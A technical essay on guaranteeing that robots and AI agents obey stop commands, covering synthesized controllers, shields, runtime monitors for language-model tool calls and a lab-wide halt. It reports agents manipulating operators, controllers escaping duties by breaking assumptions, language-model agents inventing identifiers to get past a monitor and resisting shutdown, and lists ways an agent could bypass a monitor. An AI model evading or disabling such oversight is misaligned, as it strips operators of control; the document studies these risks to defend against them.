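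Other forms of manipulation are harder to formalize. Thornley lists misleading arguments, promises, threats, decoy buttons and the use of other agents, and sees no simple formula for deciding whether an action counts as manipulating the button. A misleading argument may consist entirely of true statements. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare doesn't rule out manipulation, because an agent can make people less likely to use their power to stop it without harming anybody. Clark's argument assumes an agent that maximizes expected attainment of its goal, so it doesn't apply to a synthesized controller. But a controller may still manipulate its operator if that is a way to satisfy its specification.

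If the agent writes messages in ordinary language, the designer can restrict it to a fixed list of messages and attach a condition to each one. For example, the agent could send "The brakes are faulty" only while `fault` is true. The agent then can't invent a persuasive argument for leaving it switched on, but it also can't warn its operator about a danger that nobody put on the list.

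## What happened when synthesized controllers ran on robots

The Lego forklift is a direct test of whether a proved requirement to stop holds on a real machine, because its emergency-off button is an input of the synthesized controller. Maoz and Ringert ran both versions on the robot, the slow one, which read the button about every two seconds, and the continuous one, which read it about every 50 milliseconds.

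The slow version never interrupts a movement, because each movement ends before the controller reads the button again. The controller depends on the two-second delay even though no formula mentions it. When it ran without the delay, the forklift drove over cargo that it should already have lifted. The forklift could also start dropping cargo at a station, drive off before finishing, detect the falling cargo as an obstacle and try to get clear of it.

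### Two bad sensor readings

The continuous version responded to the button sooner, but its sensor readings were less reliable because it took them while moving. Maoz and Ringert describe two resulting failures.

In one case, the station sensor reported a station where there was none. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. The specification assumes that the reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, so the correct reading broke the assumption. The forklift then stopped repeatedly and never drove on.

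In the other, an obstacle was right at the distance sensor's threshold, and the reading flickered between "blocked" and "clear". Each flicker counted as a new obstacle. The specification assumes at most two low obstacles between stations, so the flickering soon broke that assumption too. The forklift kept driving forward and no longer stopped at obstacles.

Here the sensors broke a safety assumption by accident, whereas in the earlier case the controller itself caused the failure by parking at a station for good, which let it avoid its task. Under strict semantics, one such breach formally cancels every guarantee for the rest of the run, including the duty to stop, even if every later reading is correct. The robot's behavior then depends on how the generated code handles a situation the synthesis algorithm never had to consider.

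Maoz and Ringert don't report whether the emergency-off button still worked during either failure. It may have, but the proof no longer guaranteed that it would.

The continuous version reads the button and sensors forty times as often as the slow one. Any sensor reading may break an assumption, and the controller is then no longer required to stop. Shortening the cycle to make the robot stop sooner may therefore make the guarantee less likely to last.

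### Interrupting an action halfway

One way to fit slow actions into a sequence of steps is to wait for every movement to finish. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control*, by Raman, Piterman and colleagues, compares three others, using a robot that moves between two rooms and must turn on its camera when it sees a person.

- **Instant actions.** Synthesis treats every action as instantaneous. On the robot, the movement comes first and the other actions follow once it is over. If a person appears as the robot sets off, the camera stays off until the robot reaches the next room.
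- **Fast and slow actions.** All the actions in a step start together. Synthesis also checks the state in between, where the camera is already on but the robot is still in the old room. The guarantee assumes that the inputs don't change during a movement, so the robot ignores any change until it arrives.
- **Separate start and completion.** An output starts an action, and a new input reports when the action is complete. An action can then last for many steps, and the controller can respond to its inputs at each of them.

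The choice of how to model action timing matters a great deal when a stop command arrives while the robot is moving between two rooms. If actions are modeled as fast or slow, the robot may ignore the command until it reaches the next room, even though the controller provably satisfies G (stop → halt). If actions are modeled as instant, the robot can abandon a movement, but it may have to wait for a movement to end before switching off a tool. Only modeling the start and completion of actions separately lets the controller respond immediately whatever the robot is doing.

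That responsiveness requires some computation. In a larger example, the robot crosses a building where stop signs can block certain rooms. All the runs were simulated.

| Treatment of actions | Synthesis time | States of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.12 seconds | 98 |
| Fast and slow | 0.14 seconds | 98 |
| Separate start and completion | 2.18 seconds | 552 |

Even with separate inputs for completion, the designer has to decide what interrupting an action means. In Raman and colleagues' model, setting an output such as the camera's to true starts turning it on, and setting it to false starts turning it off, so no value means "leave it as it is". If a forklift's fork worked this way, a stop duty that set every output to false would lower a half-raised fork, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The designer needs a third value that holds the fork in place.

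The completion input also has no value for "half done". A half-raised fork counts as not raised, so the controller will start the lift again when it resumes after an interruption. Restarting is fine for a fork, but a robot interrupted while pouring a drink would pour a full measure into a half-full cup.

Raman and colleagues assume that the environment ensures that, infinitely often, either an action completes or the controller changes its command for that action. If an operator interrupts every attempt, the changed commands satisfy this assumption and no action ever has to complete. A task that requires completed actions therefore needs a clause that releases the controller from that requirement in this case.

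The stop signs show the danger of leaving timing out of the model. Suppose a robot can go forward through either of two rooms, and a stop sign keeps switching between them faster than the robot can turn and drive. If the model treats actions as instantaneous, a controller exists, because the robot can always enter the open room at once. A real robot running that controller would turn back and forth at the start forever. If the model separates the start of an action from its completion, the specification is unrealizable, so the designer learns of the problem before running the robot.

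Raman and colleagues make the specification realizable again by assuming that no sign appears in a room the robot is already heading for. That may be reasonable for signs, but for an operator's stop command it would mean assuming that nobody tells the robot to stop while it is on its way to a room.

### From a specification to a flying robot

*Realizability Is Not Enough* extends the idea of treating an action's start and completion separately to actions that can fail. It presents a pipeline for ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The user specifies the preconditions, effects and possible outcomes of each robot action, such as moving or grabbing an item.

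1. It generates a GR(1) specification from these descriptions and the task.
2. It tests whether the specification is well-separated.
3. It runs the synthesis tool Slugs.
4. It audits the resulting controller and rejects it if the audit finds a fault.
5. It merges equivalent states.
6. It turns the result into a state machine for FlexBE (the Flexible Behavior Engine), a program that runs robot behaviors and lets operators take part in them.

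The study covers four domains: a coffee machine, a simulated delivery robot, a quadcopter, and a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers. It makes six comparisons because the coffee machine has versions with and without possible failures, and the delivery robot has versions with and without doors to open.

In each, the researchers tried two encodings. The "one-hot" encoding has a separate Boolean variable for every action and every outcome. The enumerated encoding stores the current action as a number and shares the outcomes "completed" and "failure" among all the actions. For the quadcopter, the enumerated encoding reduces the Boolean inputs from 84 to 2 and the outputs from 91 to 46. The table gives the time to decide realizability for the formulation the researchers recommend, which has a release clause for failed actions.

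| Domain | One-hot | Enumerated | States after merging (one-hot, enumerated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine, no failures | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | 3 or 4, 4 |
| Coffee machine, failures | 2.1 ms | 0.06 ms | 3, 4 |
| River crossing | 54 ms | 91 ms | 23, 23 |
| Delivery robot, no doors | 449 s | 149 s | 19, 19 |
| Delivery robot, doors | 25,842 s | 235 s | 27, 27 |
| Quadcopter | 20 s | 9 s | 77, 106 |

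The enumerated encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. For the delivery robot with doors, it took about four minutes to produce a controller, while the one-hot encoding took more than seven hours to produce one of the same size. That comparison used only a single ordering of the variables, though, and in a separate test of the enumerated version, the slowest ordering took 99 times as long as the fastest.

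### Controllers that passed synthesis and failed the audit

In the alternative formulation, which uses the `pending` variable, the delivery robot could abandon its task forever. The same fault appeared when the researchers added doors, and again in the quadcopter's specification under both the one-hot and enumerated encodings. Deciding realizability for the quadcopter took 9.4 hours with the one-hot encoding. With the enumerated encoding, it was still unfinished after 24 hours on the same machine and took 16.6 hours on a faster one. Both controllers then failed the audit.

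The researchers also tried an obvious repair, adding a guarantee that each action will, infinitely often, either have no unfinished attempt or be under way again. For the delivery robot, Slugs returned a controller with the same transitions, including the trap. The new guarantee is a liveness guarantee, so like the others, it no longer has to hold once the controller has made the assumption false.

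The auditor treats the controller as a graph. It first follows every reachable transition and checks that each action gets exactly one outcome, that no two actions run at once, and that no state is a dead end. It then looks for loops from which no path leads to a loop containing the goal. It found twelve such traps in one of the delivery robot's controllers. Audit time grows linearly with the size of the graph, and the largest controller in the study had 677 states, so the audit takes little time compared with synthesis.

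A controller can pass the audit and still have faults. It passes if it can reach the goal from every state, even if it can also loop forever without reaching it. The goal may also be weak. For the quadcopter, the goal is "finished or failed", so passing shows that the program can always end but doesn't guarantee that the drone can always complete its mission.

The audit would also have missed both of the forklift's sensor failures. The graph contains only transitions that the environment's safety assumptions allow, and the forklift failed after inputs that its assumptions ruled out.

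The pipeline reduces this risk by enforcing some of its assumptions. Its specifications assume that every action eventually reports one outcome. If a real action hangs, a timer ends it and reports a failure, which the controller can handle. The forklift had no similar mechanism to turn a flickering reading into an input that its specification allowed.

### The quadcopter flights

The quadcopter, called PiHawk, flies through four gates in a tracked indoor space. Each gate has an upper and a lower opening, and the drone can pass through each opening in both directions, which gives sixteen possible passages. The controller requests a path in five segments, handles planning failures, and supervises take-off, flight and landing. An operator must approve the whole path before the drone flies it.

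The researchers first ran the controllers in a simulator and made actions fail, and the state machines followed the audited recovery steps. They then flew PiHawk more than a dozen times, using controllers from both encodings. In normal flights, the controllers completed the mission. In several others, the external position tracking briefly dropped out, and the drone's onboard software abandoned the flight path and reported a failure. Each time, the synthesized controller logged the failure, landed the drone and disarmed it.

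This is good evidence that a synthesized recovery procedure can work on hardware. But the researchers didn't record how many flights each encoding had or count the outcomes, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these flights. The onboard software also triggered the abandonment of the path, and the synthesized controller only selected what to do afterwards.

A stop requirement in this specification would have been slow to take effect. Each step of the controller lasts until the current action reports an outcome, and flying the path may take up to 30 seconds before its timer expires. If the controller guaranteed G (stop → halt), an operator who pressed stop just after the drone set off might wait half a minute for a response that still satisfied the formula. In the enumerated version, the controller could not receive a separate stop command, because its only inputs are "completed" and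 "failure". The software underneath has to interrupt the action and then report it as a failure.

### Where the operator's control sat

FlexBE grew out of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition where robots performed disaster-response tasks such as opening doors and turning valves. Team ViGIR entered with Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher et al., 2016) describes how the team's operators shared control with the robot's state machines. At a low level of autonomy, the operator approves individual decisions and can trigger transitions directly. At a high level, the system requests help only when it lacks essential data or meets an unexpected error.

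Developers could compose these state machines by hand in a graphical editor. *Reactive high-level behavior synthesis for an Atlas humanoid robot* (Maniatopoulos, Schillinger and colleagues, 2016) used synthesis to produce the high-level behavior instead. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough*, early synthesis for FlexBE assumed that every action eventually reports success or failure, and it aborted the behavior after a failure. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an abort has to leave its joints under control. "Halt" then has to mean standing still, and the balancing software must keep running after the state machine ends.

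The three robots differ in where they put the operator's influence.

| Robot | What the operator could do | Where this took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lego forklift | Press an emergency-off button | In the specification, as an input |
| Atlas | Approve decisions and trigger transitions | In FlexBE, which runs the state machine |
| PiHawk | Approve the path, and continue or abort after a failed take-off or return | In FlexBE, at fixed points in the mission |

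Only the forklift's proof covers a stop command that can arrive at any step. The synthesis proof doesn't cover an operator's control through FlexBE, but that control doesn't lapse when an assumption fails. It does depend on the connection between the operator and the robot, which the Robotics Challenge deliberately degraded. PiHawk has additional protection from independent watchdogs in its flight software, which respond to lost tracking or large deviations from the path without waiting for a person.

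Operator actions that the specification does not cover can also disrupt an otherwise correct controller. If an operator triggers the transition for "completed" when the robot has not picked up its load, the controller continues with a false record of the pickup. A safe override therefore has to update the controller's memory as well as its next action.

### Tolerating a few violations

The simplest way to handle bad readings is to assume less about the sensors. Maoz and Ringert point to a method by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu that produces controllers that tolerate a fixed number of violations of their safety assumptions. In our version for the forklift, a memory variable v starts at zero and counts how many times the station reading has changed while the forklift stood still.

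```
X v = v + 1 if stopping ∧ (X station ≠ station), and v otherwise
assumption:  G ((v = 3 ∧ stopping) → (X station) = station)
```

The assumption now permits three such changes, and only a fourth releases the controller from its guarantees. The false station that left the forklift stopping forever would have counted as one of the three, so the controller would still have had to keep all its guarantees, including its duties to stop and to make deliveries.

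A fixed allowance of violations doesn't last long on a fast robot. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, the forklift takes 72,000 readings an hour. If one in 10,000 breaks the original assumption, the fourth violation comes after about 33 minutes on average. A robot that works all day needs a limit on the rate of violations, not the total. For example, the designer could reset v to zero after a thousand consecutive readings without an error.

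More tolerance also makes the specification harder to satisfy, because the controller must meet it despite the errors. Tolerance helps only with violations the designer thought to count. A counter for station readings would not have helped with the flickering distance sensor.

Some violations are signs that the model is wrong rather than errors. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) relaxes the broken assumption and then looks for new skills, as the later *INPROVF* does. The paper demonstrates this on a Stretch, a mobile robot made by Hello Robot, in a factory-like setting. The robot doesn't have to wait for a user to supply extra assumptions, but it still needs something safe to do while it searches, because the proof no longer guarantees how its old controller will behave.

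### Falling back to a simpler controller

In layered control, the designer prepares for that interval by building several controllers, each with weaker assumptions and guarantees than the one above it. Monitors check the current layer's assumptions, and when one fails, control passes to a lower layer whose assumptions still hold. For the forklift, two layers would be enough to preserve the stop duty.

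| Layer | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | All those in the original specification | Deliver cargo, avoid obstacles, halt on command |
| Lower | None | Never drive towards a detected obstacle, halt on command |

The lower controller is easy to synthesize because a forklift that stands still satisfies its specification. Its guarantees hold even after a bad reading because they assume nothing about the readings. The switch to it need not cause a delay, because the environment moves first in each step. The monitor can therefore detect a forbidden reading before any controller responds to it, and the lower controller can choose the output for that same step.

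In the flickering-sensor failure, the third apparent obstacle would have triggered the switch. The forklift might have stopped working, but it would still have had to stop at obstacles and obey the button. Once the readings looked normal again, the monitor could restart the upper controller from a suitable state. The condition that the assumptions have held "at every step so far" would then cover only the steps since the restart.

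A lower layer is useful only if it can take over from wherever the upper one has brought the robot. For a forklift that halts at once, it can take over from any state. But if the drone's lower controller must land it within three steps, the upper one has to keep the drone at or below three metres throughout the mission, so the fallback restricts the drone even if it is never used. The lower controller also still depends on the assumption about the drone's rate of descent.

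All the layers still depend on the software that reads the button and drives the motors. If that software crashes, a lower controller on the same computer may crash too. A relay that cuts the forklift's motor power when somebody presses the button would still work. The designer could also keep the stop requirement in the specification, so that the controller suspends deliveries when it has to stop.

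## Enforcing a stop on an agent that was not synthesized

The forklift's fallback layer would work just as well beneath a controller that was not synthesized. This is useful because the most capable agents today are trained neural networks, and nobody can determine what a network is guaranteed to do by reading its weights. Synthesis can still produce a separate component that checks each action such an agent proposes before the action takes effect.

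### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a program that watches another program's actions and halts it at the first violation can enforce only safety properties. At any moment the monitor has observed only a finite part of a run, so it can act only on violations that a finite part can reveal. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models.

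The stop duty G (stop → halt) is enforceable in this sense because a single step with the button down and the motors running violates it. The delivery task is not enforceable in this sense because it is a liveness duty, so no delay proves a violation. A monitor that halted an idle robot would only prevent it from delivering anything. A component that can also insert actions could drive the robot to the delivery point itself, but it would have to be able to do the whole task, which would make the learned agent redundant.

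Language-model agents usually work in sessions that end, so a monitor can check some liveness requirements when the session ends. If a rule says that every refund must eventually receive a confirmation, Xiao and colleagues' monitor treats a missing confirmation as pending until the end of the session. It then prompts the agent to send the confirmation and records a failure if the agent doesn't. This method doesn't help enforce "stop eventually", because the agent could keep acting until the session ended anyway.

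### How a shield works

A shield is a monitor that replaces a forbidden action instead of ending the run. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis in 2015, building on an older design in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017), in *DCSYNTH*, describe the standard algorithm for the safety game that shield synthesis relies on.

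1. Start with every state of the model that breaks no safety rule.
2. Remove each state in which some input leaves only outputs that lead out of the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops changing.

The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits every output that keeps the system within them. The agent chooses among these outputs, whereas a GR(1) controller has to follow one way of reaching its goals.

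The shield reads the inputs and the agent's proposed output, then sends on an output that always meets the safety rules and differs from the proposal as little as possible. The 2015 version could deviate for at most k steps after an error, which suits a controller that rarely makes errors. An agent that keeps trying to move after a stop command makes an error at every step. Enforcing the stop therefore requires a later kind of shield, also covered by Wakankar and colleagues, that tolerates bursts of errors.

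Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. An agent that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions to see what happens, so the shield has to work during training as well as afterwards. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the shield can substitute the permitted action the agent ranks highest or a random permitted one.

### When a relay does the same job

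A designer who needs only an immediate halt gains nothing from synthesis. For "stop at once", the method reduces to replacing whatever the agent proposes with a halt while the stop command is on. The algorithm removes no states because the agent can halt from any of them, so nothing needs to be computed in advance. A programmer can write the rule in one line, and a relay in the power line has the same effect without software.

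Synthesis is worth the effort when stopping takes several steps and the agent can reach a state from which it can no longer stop safely. In such a state, a rule that takes effect only when somebody presses the button is too late, so the shield has to restrict the agent before anyone asks it to stop.

### A drone that can always land

In our own example, a learned agent flies the drone described earlier, which can rise to 10 metres and must not fall. The drone now has a battery. In each step, it uses two units of charge to climb one metre, one unit to hover or descend one metre, and none on the ground. After a stop command, it must descend at every step and switch off its motors once it has landed.

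Suppose the drone takes off with 20 units of battery and the agent climbs to 9 metres, which leaves 2 units. If somebody then presses stop, the one-line rule makes the drone descend, but the battery runs out two steps later and the drone falls from 7 metres.

A shield prevents this by keeping the drone out of such states. Let h be the height and b the remaining charge. In still air, the algorithm first removes the states in which the drone is airborne without charge, and then removes the following.

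```
excluded  b = 0 with h ≥ 1
pass 1    b = 1 with h ≥ 2
pass 2    b = 2 with h ≥ 3
...
pass 9    b = 9 with h = 10
end       safe states: b ≥ h
```

Each pass goes back one more step and removes the states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a drone at 2 metres with one unit of charge can still fly, but any action it takes next will leave it airborne with an empty battery.

Wind makes the safe set smaller. Suppose a gust can cancel a descent, but never twice in a row. Each metre may then take two steps, so a drone that hasn't just been hit by a gust needs 2h units to be sure of landing. The table shows when the shield permits each action.

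| Action | In still air | With gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | Always | Always |
| Hover | b ≥ h + 1 | b ≥ 2h + 1 |
| Climb | b ≥ h + 3 | b ≥ 2h + 4 |

With 20 units, the shielded drone can climb to 6 metres in still air and to 5 metres if gusts are possible. Since it can always descend safely, the duty to stop never conflicts with the ban on falling. The drone lands within 10 steps of any stop command in still air and within 20 with gusts, the same deadlines that made the earlier specification realizable.

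The agent needs extra battery capacity for this on every flight, even if nobody presses stop. A battery of 20 units is enough for reaching 10 metres alone, but with this requirement the agent needs 30 in still air and 40 with gusts.

An engineer could have worked out these inequalities by hand. If the wind varied by location and the drone could land only on certain roofs, there would probably be no short formula, but the algorithm would run the same way. Its answer would still depend on the battery drain rate assumed in the model.

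### Repairing a shield while the agent runs

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when such a figure is wrong. One of their two test cases is the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, so the oxygen is comparable to the drone's battery. During training, the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to a certain level.

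A shield computed from the old rate failed in essentially every test episode. The adaptive shield kept to its rules in all of them. It adds a checker that compares events with the specification's assumptions. When an event violates an assumption, the system pauses the agent, learns a weaker assumption that fits what happened, and computes a new shield. If the new specification is unrealizable, the system also weakens guarantees. In Seaquest, it dropped some of the requirements that the agent reach divers but kept the oxygen rule. The agent scored 59 points on average, compared with about 20 for two methods that only train an agent to respect a safety limit.

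Their other test case is the mine pump, again with the mistaken assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The agent also earns a reward that is not part of the specification, and values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
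| Learned agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learned agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The second and last rows provide the best evidence for combining learning with synthesis. Both controllers kept all the rules, but the shielded agent earned a much better reward than the synthesized controller, which could not optimize for reward. The repair was also sound, because it suspended the duty to pump while there is methane, whereas the repair discussed earlier made an exception to the ban on pumping.

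The fixed shield failed when water and methane coincided, because no action satisfied both rules and the shield then let the agent's own action through. A shield that enforces a stop should instead halt the agent whenever it finds no permitted action, provided that halting is safe.

Repair can also come too late. If the drone is at 5 metres with exactly 5 units left and its battery starts to drain twice as fast, no new shield can land it. Georgescu and colleagues prove that their procedure always yields a realizable specification that fits the run so far, but it may weaken a guarantee to do so. A designer should therefore keep a reserve of charge and leave the stop rule out of the specification that the program may repair. The immediate halt needs no model, so a separate component can enforce it.

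Their shield comes from the winning region of the whole GR(1) game, not just from its safety rules, so it also blocks actions after which the agent could no longer reach its goals. It doesn't make the agent pursue those goals. But if the specification isn't well-separated, the winning region includes states from which the controller wins by making an assumption false, so the shield would let the warehouse robot hide from its inspector.

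### Rules for agents that call tools

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. These calls are a natural place for a monitor to intervene. If `latched` is true from a stop command until a reset, and `call` is true when the agent proposes any tool call, the stop duty can be written in one line.

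```
G (latched → ¬call)
```

Recent monitors enforce more complicated rules about the order of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is still writing it. For example, a shop's customer service agent may open an order only after it has confirmed who the customer is and that the order is theirs. Agent-C translates the rules into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether adding the proposed call to the calls so far would break one. If so, the model goes back and writes something else.

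On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent, because Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. A stop command should instead end generation altogether, because every call is then forbidden and the steered model would keep rewriting its call until it reached the retry limit.

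Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract made up of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee by the agent, as in GR(1), and turn both parts into small automata that track the session. They compared these contracts with other safeguards on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including tasks that the written procedures forbade. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best models.

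| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures written into the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent. This kind of monitor checks the action itself, so what it blocks doesn't depend on how well the model understands or follows instructions.

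This is especially useful for stop commands, because language models' compliance with shutdown has varied with the wording of the request. Thorstad notes that the resistance described earlier also disappeared when researchers explained the reason for the shutdown, even though that reason was to replace the models with a more capable system.

Under the contracts, the monitor can hold back incoming information that violates an assumption, which protects the agent from bad data. But if somebody wrote an assumption that no stop command arrives during a refund, the monitor could withhold the command from the agent. The earlier rule that no assumption may mention the stop command is therefore especially important here.

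Blocking can also keep an agent from completing its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a test with two small open-weight models in which the monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor refused a call, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past it. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single study, and the results of Agent-C and the contracts suggest that the loss in task completion is avoidable.

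A stop command is meant to interrupt the task, so lost work is not an objection to it. The agents' response to refusals is more worrying. An agent that looks for another route after each refusal may do the same after a stop, and it will evade the stop if any route bypasses the monitor.

The survey also finds that runtime monitors guarantee only a single step or a short stretch of future behaviour. Such a monitor would have let the drone climb to 9 metres, because no single metre of the climb breaks a rule. ProbGuard, one system in the survey, uses past runs to estimate how likely a violation is to follow. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. That may be enough time to stop a car, but the warnings rely on statistical estimates and don't provide the guarantee that the drone's shield does.

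Software agents can face the drone's problem too. In another example of our own, an agent moves customer records between two databases by deleting each batch from the old one, then writing it to the new one. A stop between the two calls leaves the batch in neither database. A shield that looked ahead would permit the deletion only once the new copy existed, or only if the agent could restore the batch within k calls. To compute such a shield, the designer would need a model of what each tool does to the data, which the monitors above don't require.

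None of this work appears to test a stop command. The methane rule comes closest, but a sensor triggers it, not a person. The four benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues use cover operating procedures, hidden malicious instructions, risky behaviour and company policy. The survey compares seven systems by the kinds of safety they address, but those kinds don't include stopping or interruption. The one-line stop rule would be easy to add to any of these monitors, but nobody seems to have published how an agent behaves after such a rule blocks it.

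### A halt for a whole research laboratory

The largest stop mechanism that a developer has described is much closer to the relay than to a synthesized shield. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes a central halt among the company's safeguards, and *Control Room* describes it in more detail. The system connects every research job that runs a model, and it stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output also stops.

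The last property distinguishes a good relay from a bad one. A relay that needs power to keep the circuit closed stops the machine when the power fails, but one that needs power to open the circuit leaves the machine running.

This is "stop within k steps" from earlier, with the deadline in seconds. An agent that makes one tool call per second could make 35 more calls before the halt took effect, in addition to any it made while people noticed the problem and decided to halt it. A complete stop also has to end any programs the model has already started, because they can keep running after its output stops, just as the forklift's fork kept rising after the controller stopped sending commands.

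### Why an undecidability theorem doesn't rule out shields

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves a result that seems to threaten any such guarantee. If an attacker can rewrite an agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. For any program P, we can build an agent that does nothing but run P and then misbehaves if P finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent ever misbehaves would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The paper extends the result to agents under the oversight methods that researchers have proposed so far, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

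The paper names three ways to deal with the theorem: restrict agents to a class for which the question is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. It considers people unlikely to restrict their agents, so it limits the check to a fixed number of steps, which lets a randomized algorithm answer the question in a reasonable time. An agent that misbehaves only after the last of those steps would pass the check.

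A synthesized controller belongs to the restricted class. It has finitely many states, so a program can follow every transition and see whether any path leads to a violation. The agent in the proof has no such limit, because P may need any amount of memory. (Every real computer has finite memory too, but far too many states to search.)

A shield avoids the problem differently, because it does not rely on predicting the agent. The safety game treats the agent's proposal as another input that can take any value, so an agent rewritten by an attacker is no harder to contain than the original. With a battery of 20 units, the drone model has 462 states, from 11 heights, 21 charge levels and a two-valued memory variable for gusts. The algorithm checks every state, and the result holds for any agent and for an unlimited time. It remains undecidable whether the agent would resist shutdown if it could.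 The shield guarantees only that, in the model, no proposal can take the drone out of the safe states.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds outside the model only if the monitor observes everything relevant that the agent does. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which hidden instructions tried to make an agent misbehave. Their monitor missed some attacks, and 82 per cent of those involved no malicious tool call. In some, the agent caused harm through its written answer. A stop rule on tool calls has the same gap, because a stopped agent that can still send messages could ask a person to run a command.

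The monitor must also translate events correctly into the variables of its specification. Georgescu and colleagues use one function to turn the state of the world into inputs such as `methane`, and another to turn the agent's actions into outputs such as `pump`. The proof takes both functions as given. For the drone, a faulty altimeter that reads 3 metres at a height of 8 metres would make the shield permit a climb that leaves too little charge to land. For a software agent, the actions are harder to translate than the state. A call that runs a script looks the same to the monitor whether the script sorts a list or sends a thousand emails, unless the monitor inspects the script or controls what the script can access.

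Finally, the agent must not be able to change or bypass the monitor. The drone's model contains heights and charges but not the shield's program, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that rewrites that program. A drone's flight agent may be unable to do this, but an agent that administers a company's computers may well have permission to edit the monitor's rules, restart it without them, or start a second copy of itself on a machine that the monitor doesn't cover. Operators can reduce the risk by running the monitor on separate hardware, with passwords the agent doesn't have, and by configuring every tool to reject calls that haven't come through the monitor.
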